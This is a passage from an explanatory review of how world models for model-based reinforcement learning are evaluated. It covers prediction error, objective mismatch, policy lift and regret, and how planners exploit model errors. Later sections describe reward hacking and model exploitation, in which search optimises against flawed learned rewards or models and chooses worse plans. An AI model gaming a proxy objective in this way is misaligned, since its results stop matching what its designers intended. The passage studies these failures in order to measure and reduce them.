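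The value function, like the model, may also fail on unfamiliar actions. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) gave MuZero agents the real simulator instead of the learned model, and a breadth-first search that doesn't use the policy prior. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and picking the one that led to the highest value was much worse than following the prior. The value function was the only learned part still in use, so the collapse probably happened because it overrated actions the agent seldom took. Hamrick and colleagues also found that planning helped mostly during training. Agents that searched during training but not during testing reached a median of 90% of full MuZero's performance.

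Later work explains how MuZero can play so well despite all this. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an extra network to turn hidden states back into pictures. In 9×9 Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the pictures were accurate for a few moves and blurry after 20. In Atari games, balls and ghosts blurred or disappeared. The Gomoku search even examined impossible positions, such as those reached by placing a stone on an occupied point or by playing on after one side had won. Pictures of these positions were also blurry, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game.

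Guei and colleagues found that in Go some value estimates were too high and others too low, so averaging over many positions reduced the error. More search improved play in both board games tested. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors had accumulated.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) later found similar gaps in value functions for simulated robots. It tested TD-MPC2, the robot-control system from the action-perturbation experiments, on the actions of a much stronger policy for a running dog. A version trained without its planner badly underestimated the value of those actions and gave nearly the same value to every episode. A version trained with the planner, which tries many random action sequences as well as those suggested by TD-MPC2's own policy, had much smaller errors.

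But a planner can also let an error persist. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) points out that an agent following only its value function would visit a state whose value it overestimates, receive a poor return and correct the estimate. If a planner looks one step further and avoids that state, the agent never collects the data needed to correct its estimate.

### Moving the error without changing its size

These studies compare models that differ in many ways at once. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) isolated the effect of which parts of the state a model predicts wrongly. In their 8×8 gridworld, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 moves. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are distractions,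 including a colour that stays fixed for each episode, a bit that flips at every step and the coordinates of two moving objects.

Wang and colleagues built 48 models by adding random noise to the true rules, combining eight noise levels for the relevant numbers with six for the irrelevant ones. With each model, the same planner tried all 256 sequences of four moves, looked up the exact value of each predicted end state, made the first move of the best sequence and planned again. They also added seven neural networks trained on recorded moves and used to plan two moves ahead, bringing the total to 55 models.

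They compared two measures of error over ten predicted steps. Total error averages the squared error over all 12 numbers. *Decision-relevant prediction error*, or DRPE, is

DRPE = average over steps of Σ w_j (ŝ_j − s_j)²

where ŝ_j and s_j are the predicted and true values of number j, and the weight w_j is zero for anything irrelevant. Across the 55 models, the rank correlation with the planner's success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success.

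Two models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with noise only on irrelevant numbers reached the goal in 97% of episodes, as often as a perfect model. The other, which had most of its error on the relevant numbers, reached it in 37%.

Part of this result follows from the design. The planner looks up values using only the six relevant numbers, so noise on the others can't change its choice, as Wang and colleagues prove. The experiment also measured the effect of noise on the relevant numbers. Success stayed at 97% with noise of up to a tenth of a grid cell per step, then fell to 85% at a fifth of a cell and 37% at about a third. The planner rounds positions to the nearest cell, so small errors have no effect until they add up enough to cross a boundary. The same noise did more harm to planners that looked further ahead.

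Prediction errors that are harmless with one planner could also be harmful with another. If a planner uses a learned reward or value network that responds to background features, errors in predicting those features could change which action it chooses, even if the task's designer meant them to be irrelevant.

### The same models on a new task

Wang and colleagues then changed the task but not the world. The fixed colour now showed which of two goals was right, and reaching the wrong one ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared a model with noise on the colour to one with the same amount of noise on the flipping bit.

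| Noise on | Total error | Success, original task | Success, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.310 | 97% | 82% |
| Flipping bit | 0.333 | 97% | 97% |

In 35 of 240 episodes on the new task, the model with the wrong colour led the agent into the hazard. The two models had tied on the original task, but on the new one the model with the lower total error did worse. Wang and colleagues call this, somewhat loosely, a reversal of rankings. As in the two-state example, the error about the colour did no harm until the colour affected the reward.

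### Where the better measure fails

DRPE did much less well on the seven neural networks, whose errors had not been arranged in advance:

| Training | Recorded moves | Total error | DRPE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers equal | 20,000 | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Extra weight on key and door events | 20,000 | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
| Less weight on relevant numbers | 20,000 | 0.168 | 0.105 | 40% |
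| More weight on relevant numbers | 20,000 | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
| Relevant numbers only | 20,000 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |
| All numbers equal | 12,000 | 0.355 | 0.383 | 70% |
| All numbers equal | 4,000 | 0.187 | 0.125 | 47% |

The network with the lowest DRPE succeeded in only 4% of episodes, while the one with the highest succeeded in 70%. Among these seven networks, both measures had a rank correlation of +0.43 with success, so larger errors, if anything, went with better planning. Seven networks are too few to establish that trend, but enough to show that DRPE can't be relied on to choose between learned models. The −0.84 correlation came mostly from the 48 artificial models.

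Wang and colleagues attribute the 4% result to drift. Training ignored the irrelevant numbers, but the network still took its own predictions of them as input for the next step, so its rollouts moved away from the training data. DRPE didn't detect the problem because it averages over the kinds of actions in the records, which aren't the ones a planner tries.

A low average error can also hide a failure to predict one decisive event. Wang and colleagues trained a separate network on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. When the agent did reach the key, the network gave "has the key" a score of 0.19, below the 0.5 needed to open the door. The planner therefore treated every route through the door as useless, and the agent never reached the goal. Yet the network's average error on the "has the key" score was 0.070, slightly lower than a competent network's 0.080.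 Giving key and door events extra weight in training produced the best result in the table, although its lead of four percentage points is within the statistical error.

Outside a designed gridworld, someone also has to decide which numbers are relevant. When Wang and colleagues wrongly counted the colour as relevant on the original task, the correlation between DRPE and success among the 48 artificial models weakened from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out relevant numbers did not weaken it, but only because the artificial noise affected all six together. They also tried a measure closer to value equivalence, the squared difference between the true values of the predicted and actual states. Its correlation with success was also −0.98, but it requires the exact value function, which is rarely available for larger problems.

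Finally, they tried to estimate relevance from data. They trained a value function using a learned model and measured how much the function's output changed when they altered each number. This method put 39% to 42% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error did.

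## What does success at the task show about the model, and what does it hide?

Low prediction error doesn't guarantee good decisions, so another way to test a world model is to use it to control something and count how often the system succeeds. But the success rate measures the whole system, and the world model is only one part of it. In recent experiments, some systems have succeeded with models that rank plans poorly, and others have done badly with a perfect simulator in place of the model.

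### Accurate models that control badly

Engineers usually train a model to give recorded transitions a high likelihood, then use it to find actions with a high reward, even though reward isn't part of the training objective. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and measured this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of Cart Pole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, planned with each one, and compared the reward from planning with the likelihood the model gave to test data. Models with higher likelihood tended to lead to higher reward when the test data came from expert behaviour, but there was no clear relationship when the data covered the whole range of states.

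They also tracked individual models through training. On Cart Pole, the reward could peak long before the validation error stopped falling, so training until the error stopped falling could produce a worse controller.

A third experiment tried to lower the reward a model earned without making the model less accurate. It started with a Cart Pole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, that would lower the reward but not the likelihood, which measures accuracy. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. The original and altered models' plans looked much alike except around one time step. Ordinary training might not produce a model like this, but if it did, the usual accuracy check wouldn't reveal the problem.

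Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to training data near an expert's path. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing the expert's path in advance, and models trained too close to that path failed when the controller strayed from it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many remedies proposed by then, but most algorithms still trained their models for accuracy.

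The mismatch also appears when the world model is a language model. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests language models as advisers to an agent in a turn-based strategy world. Opus and Sol scored lower than Kimi at forecasting, but their advice produced larger estimated gains. They were also the best at inferring hidden facts and at predicting the direction of an action's effect, two skills that the forecasting score doesn't measure.

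### Video generators as advisers

Modern video generators can produce very convincing pictures of the future. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *World-in-World*, tested whether these pictures help an agent act. They connected about ten image and video generators to the same control loop:

1. A base policy proposes several plans.
2. A translation layer turns each plan into whatever input the generator accepts, such as a text prompt, a camera path or a series of low-level actions.
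3. The generator predicts what the agent would see under each plan.
4. A scoring step compares the predictions with the goal and chooses a plan.
5. The agent acts, looks again and repeats the process.

The four tasks took place in simulators. In 551 episodes, the agent had to identify an object that was partly hidden or seen from an awkward angle. In 144, it had to find the place where a photograph was taken. It also had to explore buildings to answer 184 questions, and to do four jobs with a robot arm, 50 times each.

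The main base policy was a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. It identified 50.3% of the objects alone and between 55.4% and 64.8% with a generator added. Its success at finding the photographed place rose from 35.4% to as much as 46.5%. The robot arm's success rate rose only from 44.5% to 46.5% with the best generator, or about four more successes in 200 episodes. Zhang and colleagues think the gain was smaller there because contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of view.

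Better-looking video did not reliably lead to more success. Further training on actions and the views that followed them was more useful. It raised a small generator (1.5 billion parameters) from 57.7% to 61.0% on object recognition, while a large one (14 billion) scored 58.3% without that training. Increasing the added data from 400 to 80,000 examples raised the small generator from 56.8% to 61.0% and the large one from 60.3% to 63.3%. More computation during the task also helped. The small generator's success rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when it made 11 predictions per episode instead of three.

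Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality. Their evidence is suggestive but has two weaknesses. First, they measure controllability by how closely the predicted view resembles the real view after the same action, so a model can score well just by being accurate in general. Second, the best result on object recognition, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that they controlled through text and did not train further.

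### What kind of evidence supports which claim

Yu and colleagues regard the use of video quality to judge world models as a return of objective mismatch. Their eight-level ladder sorts the common tests by how directly they bear on decisions:

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the output look real? | Image quality scores, human preference |
| 1 | Does it match a recorded future? | Pixel or feature error on held-out recordings |
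| 2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Ratings by vision-language models |
| 3 | Does it obey physics? | Tests of contact, depth and object permanence |
| 4 | Does changing the action change the outcome correctly? | Different actions from the same starting point |
| 5 | Does it predict reward or success? | Reward error, calibrated success probabilities |
| 6 | Does it rank policies correctly? | Agreement with the policies' real performance |
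| 7 | Does using it improve decisions? | Policy lift, regret, planning success |

A model can do well at a higher level without doing well at the lower ones. For example, a model that works only with compact codes may plan well without producing any pictures. Level 1 can also underrate a model in a random environment, because the model may predict a future that was possible but differs from the recorded one.

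Yu and colleagues want researchers to declare what a model is for before testing it. The declaration covers the tasks, the kinds of policies, the form of the actions, how far ahead the model must predict, and what its predictions will be used for, such as planning or comparing policies. For the boat, it might be "choosing headings for this boat on this channel, for a planner that looks ten minutes ahead and replans every minute". Good predictions one second ahead or a realistic video of the water would then be weak evidence that the model is fit for that purpose.

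They also advise against averaging the levels into one score, because good pictures could then make up for a wrong response to actions. If a leaderboard needs a single number, they suggest setting it to zero for any model that fails level 4, 5 or 6.

Level 7 is the most direct test of usefulness, but Yu and colleagues call it "entangled" because the result also depends on the reward model, the optimizer, the planning horizon and the handling of uncertainty. Many of the robot-learning papers they reviewed report the final policy's success but check the world model mainly with image metrics, so readers can't tell how much of the success came from the world model.

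### Lift and regret

*Policy lift*, the gain over a baseline policy, is easy to misread because it depends so much on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues combined the same 14-billion-parameter generator with two different base policies on the photograph-finding task:

| Base policy | Success alone | Success with the generator | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 2.1% | 22.9% | 20.8 points |
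| Vision-language model | 35.4% | 45.1% | 9.7 points |

The lift in the first row is twice as large, but the resulting agent succeeds half as often. Both rows use the same generator, so neither the lift nor the success rate depends on the generator alone.

Regret measures the distance from the best result instead of from a baseline. Yu and colleagues define the regret of a whole policy as

J(best reference policy) − J(policy obtained with the model)

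Selection regret applies the same idea to a single choice from a fixed set of plans. Because the set is fixed, neither the baseline nor the quality of the proposals affects the comparison between two models. Measuring selection regret requires carrying out every plan from the same starting point, which usually means using a simulator. A model with low selection regret can still fail at the task if all the proposed plans are bad.

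### Taking a planner apart

*pico-WAM* is a small system built to separate these influences. One network contains both a policy that imitates demonstrations and a world model that predicts what actions will do. The task is Push-T, and the main measure is coverage, the largest share of the target that the block covers during an episode.

The training data came from 206 demonstrations. The researchers made a second dataset by adding *branches*. They returned a simulator to every fourth recorded state, applied eight randomly altered actions and recorded what happened, which produced 6,013 branches. They ran the training 15 times with each dataset. To plan, the system takes a 12-step proposal from its policy, varies it to make 256 candidates, and scores them by their predicted distance from the target, with a small penalty for leaving the agent far from the block. It carries out the first action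 of the best plan, then plans again.

A standard accuracy test would not have shown the benefit of the branches. On recorded expert actions, the normalised error after 15 steps was 0.011 without branches and 0.012 with them. On random actions, the branches cut the error in the block's position after ten steps from 14.8 pixels to 7.1.

The ranking test gave both kinds of model the same 256 candidates in each of 1,911 states. With branches, the rank correlation between predicted and true cost rose from 0.49 to 0.80, and selection regret fell from 7.56 to 2.77, in units close to pixels. Regret fell in all 15 training runs. Control improved as well:

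| How the system chose actions | Coverage, demonstrations only | Coverage, with branches |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy, without planning | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| Planning onward from the previous plan | 21.3% | 51.1% |
| Planning afresh from the policy's proposal | 43.8% | 78.4% |

The rise from 43.8% to 78.4% is a success for the world model by most standards, though a separate policy trained only to imitate the demonstrations, without any world model, reached 78.3%. The planner completed the task more often, reaching at least 95% coverage in 32.8% of episodes, compared with 23.3% for the imitation policy. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned the imitation policy's settings, and a stronger imitation method, Diffusion Policy, completed the task more often than the planner.

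Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the imitation policy carried out four actions between observations, while the planner observed after every action. The difference in their results therefore includes the benefit of more frequent feedback.

To find the weak part, the researchers replaced the learned components with the simulator one at a time. When the system kept its own proposals but scored them with the simulator, coverage rose by 12.2 percentage points, with gains in every run. When the system used the simulator to generate proposals but kept its learned scores, the researchers detected no gain. For this planner, better predictions of what candidate plans lead to would help more than better proposals.

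The choice of search method mattered even more. When the simulator replaced the whole world model, planning from scratch reached 89.9% coverage, while continuing from the previous plan reached only 49.4%. Someone who tested only the second method might have blamed the model for a failure that even a perfect model would not have prevented.

The predictions remained much too optimistic even after training with branches. On average, the chosen 12-step plans were predicted to make 10.9 pixels of progress but made only 1.2. The system could still do reasonably well because it carried out only the first action of each plan before taking a new observation.

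Selection regret can fall even when a model gets no better at moving the block, because the cost includes the distance between the agent and the block. In one published example, two models chose different plans and neither plan moved the block. One plan had the lower cost only because it left the agent closer to the block. The fall in regret from 7.56 to 2.77 therefore includes some improvement in approaching the block, but the results don't show how much.

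A second experiment, in which a simulated robot opens a door, gave a similar result. More varied training data cut selection regret by about 40% and raised the planner's success from 78.6% to 88.2%, but imitation succeeded 98.6% of the time. Both tasks are simple, and the models received exact positions as input, so planning might compare better with imitation on tasks where the demonstrations are less useful.

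### How search and replanning cover for a poor choice

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studied two published world models that other researchers had already shown to plan well. These models turn images into numerical codes and score a plan by how close its predicted final code is to the code of a goal image. The planner samples a batch of plans, keeps those with the best scores, samples new plans similar to them, and repeats. Zhang and Li ran the candidate plans in a simulator to see which ones worked.

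In PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a marked spot, one of the models succeeded in 91.0% of 144 episodes. But among the candidates left at the end of a search, the one with the best score succeeded 75.7% of the time and one picked at random succeeded 76.9% of the time, so choosing the final candidate by score did not improve the success rate.

The score still clearly carried some information. It had guided 30 rounds of search, and by the end nearly all the remaining plans were similar. With a much smaller search, the best-scored candidate succeeded in 56.2% of episodes and a random one in 34.0%. But in 90.3% of episodes at least one candidate would have worked, so the model often scored a failing plan above a good one that the search had found.

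The rest of the success came from searching more and from correcting mistakes, with the same world model throughout. On Push-T, a wider search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. On PointMaze, replanning raised the success rate from 77.1% to 91.0%.

Zhang and Li also tested whether bad scores came from the model's predictions or from the way the system measures distance to the goal. They replaced the predicted final code with the code of the image the plan really led to, so any remaining error had to come from the distance measure. They divided the selection regret by the regret of a random choice, which makes 0 perfect and 1 no better than chance. On PointMaze, this figure fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all of the error came from the predictions. On Push-T, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. A perfect predictor would barely help there, because the distance between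 codes is a poor measure of whether the block is in the right place.

### Testing the model without a planner

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from an AI company, removes the planner altogether. It starts with a policy that is already good at the task and never changes. The policy first plays normally and earns an average return R₁. It then plays again in a *coupled rollout*, in which it sees only the world model's predicted images while its actions still take effect in the real environment. The return it earns there is R₂, and the score is

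return retention = R₂ / R₁

The benchmark's test is like steering a boat from a screen that shows the position the model predicts. The skipper docks as usual if that position is accurate, but steers for the wrong place and misses the dock if it drifts. In a random environment, even a good model's predictions will drift from what really happened, so at fixed intervals the benchmark gives the model the real observations up to that point.

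The policy is fixed in advance because an agent trained inside a world model can learn to avoid the situations the model gets wrong. The agent's return then stays high even though the model is unreliable. Reka supplies the policy for each of the benchmark's 125 tasks, so every model is tested on the same behaviour.

The test suits a model used in place of the environment, but it is less informative about planning, because a planner also queries the model about strange actions that a competent policy would not take. The score also depends on what the policy responds to. A policy that reacts to background details may act wrongly because of an error that would not affect a planner.

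*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tests a narrower property. It focuses on cases where two actions lead to similar pictures but different outcomes, such as a push that moves a hidden object and one that misses it. If the model's internal codes for the two futures are nearly the same, a planner can't tell the actions apart.

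Zhou and Zhang's measure, *counterfactual separability*, compares pairs of imagined futures that start from the same history. It is the probability that a pair with different true outcomes is further apart in the model's codes than a pair with the same outcome. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Across five existing types of world model, separability correlated with planning success at 0.94 on a task with hidden objects and 0.95 in a maze of lookalike corridors. A sixth model, which Zhou and Zhang trained to separate such futures, had the highest separability and the highest success on both tasks. They point out that this model can't count as independent support for the measure, since it was trained for nearly the same goal.

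The comparison covers only five models, which differ in many ways besides separability. The measure also doesn't account for direction. A model that swapped left and right could keep the two futures perfectly separate and still send the robot the wrong way. Computing the measure requires the true outcomes, which Zhou and Zhang took from the simulator.

The most direct test of a planner's choices is to rank alternatives from the same state. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-WAM*, show that a model can do much worse on this test than on an easier one. In their system, a fixed policy proposes eight joint plans for a team of agents, and a world model picks the one with the highest predicted return. They first compared predicted and actual returns on recorded stretches of play that generally began in different states, and the model ordered 82% of pairs correctly. They then restored the simulator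 to one state at a time and carried out all eight proposals from there. On the five tasks that allowed this, the model ordered 58% to 74% of pairs correctly, with a mean of 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The first figure covers 29 settings and the second only five, so part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks. But there is also reason to expect a gap, because some states are much better than others and a model can rank recordings well by recognising a good state. A planner's candidates all start from the same state, so this doesn't help it choose between them.

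In one of the five tasks, four agents control the legs of a simulated ant. On recordings, the rank correlation between predicted and actual return was 0.90, the highest of any ant setting. But when comparing the eight plans from the same state, the model picked the best one no more often than chance. In full episodes, its choices earned slightly less than random choices among the same plans, 1,635 against 1,712.

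Over all 30 settings, planning still raised returns by an average of 22.0% compared with following the policy directly. The average would be about 15% without one setting, where the original score was so close to zero that a gain of 3.1 points counts as 223%. The gains were largest where the policy had room to improve and the model ranked recorded play well.

### End results or parts

Yu and colleagues accept that the end result may be enough for someone who only wants to know which of two complete systems works better. A warehouse choosing between two robots doesn't need to know either planner's selection regret. Measures of individual parts also don't always predict the end result. Regret can fall because an agent stands closer to a block it never pushes, and the decision-relevant error that Wang and colleagues measured was lowest for a network that almost always failed.

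Measuring the parts separately matters more when the rest of the system may change. The high success rate in PointMaze depended heavily on replanning. With a small search, the same model succeeded in 89.6% of episodes when it could replan, but in only 61.8% when it had to follow a single plan. A robot that has no time to replan, or whose first mistake can't be undone, is closer to the single-plan case, and its owners would be overconfident if they relied on the headline figure of 91.0%. Engineers can also use separate measurements to decide what to work on. Zhang and Li's Push-T results suggest changing how the system measures distance to the goal, while their PointMaze results suggest improving the predictions.

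It seems reasonable to use task success to decide whether to use a system, but to require evidence about its parts before crediting the world model or moving it to a different planner. Much of that evidence requires a simulator with exact resets. Running the same policy without the planner is a useful check that doesn't need one. When *pico-WAM* was trained on demonstrations alone, it reached 72.1% coverage without a planner and 43.8% with the better of the two planners, so the system did better when it didn't use its world model.

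## Why does a planner find the model's mistakes?

A planner keeps the plan with the best predicted result. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model overrates it, and a longer search finds more plans of both kinds. Predictions for chosen plans therefore tend to be more optimistic than the model's predictions in general. The *pico-WAM* plans, for example, made about a ninth of their predicted progress. When a planner picks a plan because the model wrongly rates it above a better one, this is called *model exploitation*.

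### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's score for each is the plan's true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the highest error because the plans are equally good. The highest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the chosen plan looks, on average, about 2.5 better than it is. With 1,000 plans, it looks about 3.2 better.

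This does no harm here, because every plan was equally good. If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best score among 100 is about 3.5 above the average, and half of that reflects a real difference in value. The chosen plan does worse than predicted but still much better than a random one, and a longer search would improve it further.

The model's errors are more likely to harm the decision when they are largest on bad plans. Suppose familiar plans are worth 10 and the model scores them exactly, while unfamiliar plans are worth 5 and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. If the planner tries ten unfamiliar plans, at least one scores above 10 in 39% of searches, and the planner chooses a plan worth 5 over one worth 10. If it tries 100, this happens in 99% of searches, so searching more with the same model leads to worse decisions.

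Independent errors are a fairly mild case. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, work out the worst one. Suppose a search rule gives plan i a weight w_i, where 1 is the weight it would have in a random choice among the N proposals. Then

|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σ √(average of (w_i − 1)²)

Both gains are relative to choosing at random, and σ is the standard deviation of the model's error across the proposals. An equal error on every proposal adds nothing to σ, so the boat model that was 50 metres out on every heading did no damage. For a planner that picks the best of 256 plans, the square root is about 16, so the predicted gain could be as much as 16 standard deviations too high. With independent errors, it would be about 2.8 standard deviations too high. The worst case is when the model has the same error on 255 plans and badly overrates the one it ranks first.

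### Measuring the gap

The *exploitability gap* is the predicted return of the policy or plan chosen with the model, minus the return it really earns:

gap = J_model(π̂) − J_real(π̂)

Here π̂ is the chosen policy. The gap differs from selection regret. With 100 equally good plans, the gap is 2.5 and the regret is zero. The gap can also be zero while the regret is large, if the model predicts the chosen plan's value correctly but underestimates the value of a better plan.

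A positive gap between predicted and received returns doesn't prove exploitation either, since a model may be optimistic about every plan. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners in simulation. Predicted returns exceeded received returns by 2.05 to 2.19 with 10-step plans, depending on the planner, and by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step plans. The researchers had expected some optimism because they had fitted the value function towards the better outcomes in the data. They compared the planners' gaps because a planner that follows the model's gradients might find errors that random sampling misses. The differences were small, and the researchers found no evidence that combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone.

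*Dream-MPC* reports small gaps on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright. It attributes them to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. This is only one task, with ten test episodes for each of three training runs, but it shows that optimising against a learned model doesn't always go wrong.

### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect of search directly. In their Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door to reach a goal in another room. The planner refines its plans in rounds, trying 300 in each, and they carried out the current plan after every round. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the model's predictions for the plans kept improving. For 122 of the problems, the plan from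 at least one round succeeded, but the final plan failed on 64 of those.

The researchers also compared the predicted differences in cost between candidate plans with the true differences. On average, 85% of a predicted difference was real at round 10, but only 44% was real at round 20, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

The errors came from the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving one. The model learned both rates and predicted only half the actual change in position, so the planner chose actions that were too large. The usual validation loss looked normal despite these errors.

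Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round of the search had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero. Such failures are common enough to test for, but a long search is often harmless.

A planner can exploit a learned reward in the same way. Bakshi and Bose gave their planner the true simulator, so any failure had to come from the reward model, which they trained on people's choices between pairs of recordings. For a task in which a robot arm has to open a drawer, one of the researchers compared 300 pairs without knowing which was better. Where they gave a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the weakest search, but never with stronger search. On HalfCheetah, a simulated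 running robot, stronger search lowered the true return from 480 to 262 when the planner used a reward model trained on crowd workers' labels, but raised it from 884 to 980 when the planner used the true reward.

### Why a reversed pair almost always exists

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation without reference to any planner. A model is exploitable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π' such that

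J_real(π) > J_real(π') and J_model(π') > J_model(π)

The model fails if it reverses the true ranking of at least one pair of policies. The size of its errors doesn't matter, so a model that overrates every policy by the same amount passes.

The paper proves that few imperfect models pass when the set of policies is large. The result excludes trivial cases, where the model or the environment gives every policy the same value. It also requires the set to contain an open subset, which means that around some policy, it includes every policy reached by slightly changing the action probabilities. Under these conditions, any model that doesn't order the policies exactly as the environment does must reverse some pair, ranking one policy above another when the environment ranks it below.

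The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose a skipper heads upstream with probability p near the shore and probability q in mid-channel. In reality, raising p by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the return, and raising q by 0.01 adds 0.01. The model swaps these two effects. Raising p by 0.01 and lowering q by 0.02 therefore changes the true return by 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01 but the predicted return by 0.01 − 0.06 = −0.05, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair.

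Such a change exists wherever the direction of steepest improvement differs between the model and the environment. If the two directions agreed throughout the open subset, they would agree for all policies, because each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions agreement in one small region extends everywhere. The model would then order every policy correctly, which the theorem has ruled out.

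Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem, since they also contain an open subset. Neither does considering only nearly deterministic ones.

*Reward hacking* is the corresponding failure when the reward function is wrong and the environment model is right. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that any reversed pair caused by a wrong model could also come from some wrong reward function. However, a wrong reward function can reverse some pairs that no wrong model could. For example, if the reward depends only on the action, no error about the next state can change the order of a policy that always takes action 1 and a policy that always takes action 2.

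Reward functions and models also differ when there is only a short, fixed list of policies to choose from. Under mild conditions, some imperfect reward function then orders the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair, for instance by treating two unequal policies as equal. Models have no such guarantee. This is not much of a drawback, because the counterexample in the proof is a task with three policies that every possible model ranks correctly, so it allows no imperfect rankings, safe or unsafe.

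The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but a planner need not choose the wrong member of it. Suppose three headings truly miss the dock by 10, 15 and 60 metres, and a model predicts 10, 60 and 15. The model reverses the second and third headings, but the planner still takes the first, with no selection regret. The loss from a reversal may also be tiny, as in the skipper's case, where it is 0.01. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety for imperfect models, but it doesn't establish how often planners choose badly or how large the resulting losses are.

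### How far ahead an accurate model is safe

Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduce a tolerance ε to exclude tiny reversals. A model is ε-exploitable only if the two policies differ by more than ε in the environment and by more than ε, in the opposite direction, in the model.

The *simulation lemma* connects this to the model's accuracy. It limits how wrong the value of a policy can be if every one-step prediction is nearly right. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest error in the next-state probabilities for any state and action, measured as the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Let h = 1/(1 − γ), the *effective horizon*, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. In a tight version that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024, the lemma says that for every policy

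|J_model(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

In an example of the worst case, a boat earns 1 at each step until it hits a rock, and nothing afterwards. If the boat has a chance δ of hitting the rock at each step and the model leaves the rock out, the model overstates the return by exactly this amount.

If a pair is reversed by more than ε on both sides, the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. When the lemma's bound is at most ε, no such pair can exist. Solving for h gives the *safe horizon*:

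H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.3, H = (1.3 + √(0.49 + 120)) / 2, or about 6.1 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.84. The lemma also limits selection regret at this horizon to 0.6, since the best policy could look 0.3 worse than it is and the chosen one 0.3 better.

A model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability builds up little error over six steps. With the boat's discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100, and the same model could be wrong by almost 50 out of a possible 100. To keep the tolerance at 0.3 over that horizon, the model would have to misplace less than about 0.003% of the probability.

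These figures are worst-case guarantees, and planners often do well far beyond them. They are also hard to apply because nobody knows the error δ for a learned model. It is the largest error over all states and actions, including those missing from the records. It also doesn't reflect how far off a prediction is. In a deterministic gridworld, a model that puts the agent one cell from the right place has an error of 1 for that step, and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε. The proofs cover only finite numbers of states and actions.

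### Short rollouts

The most direct response is to keep predictions short. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a rollout of five steps goes wrong about 5% of the time and one of 50 steps about 40%. MBPO, an algorithm that Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this to training. It starts from a state the agent really visited, runs the current policy in the model for a few steps, and trains the policy on the results. It then starts again from another real state, so errors have little time to build up.

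However, short rollouts leave out later consequences, so a learned value function has to estimate everything after the last predicted step. That function can be as wrong as the model about unfamiliar states. Short rollouts also don't help when a single predicted step is badly wrong.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Another approach lets the model predict further ahead but lowers the score of uncertain predictions. MOPO, an algorithm from 2020 for learning from stored data, replaces the predicted reward r with

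r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL, from the same year, is stricter. As Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe it, the algorithm adds absorbing states at highly uncertain transitions. A rollout that enters one can't leave it, so a policy gains nothing by going there.

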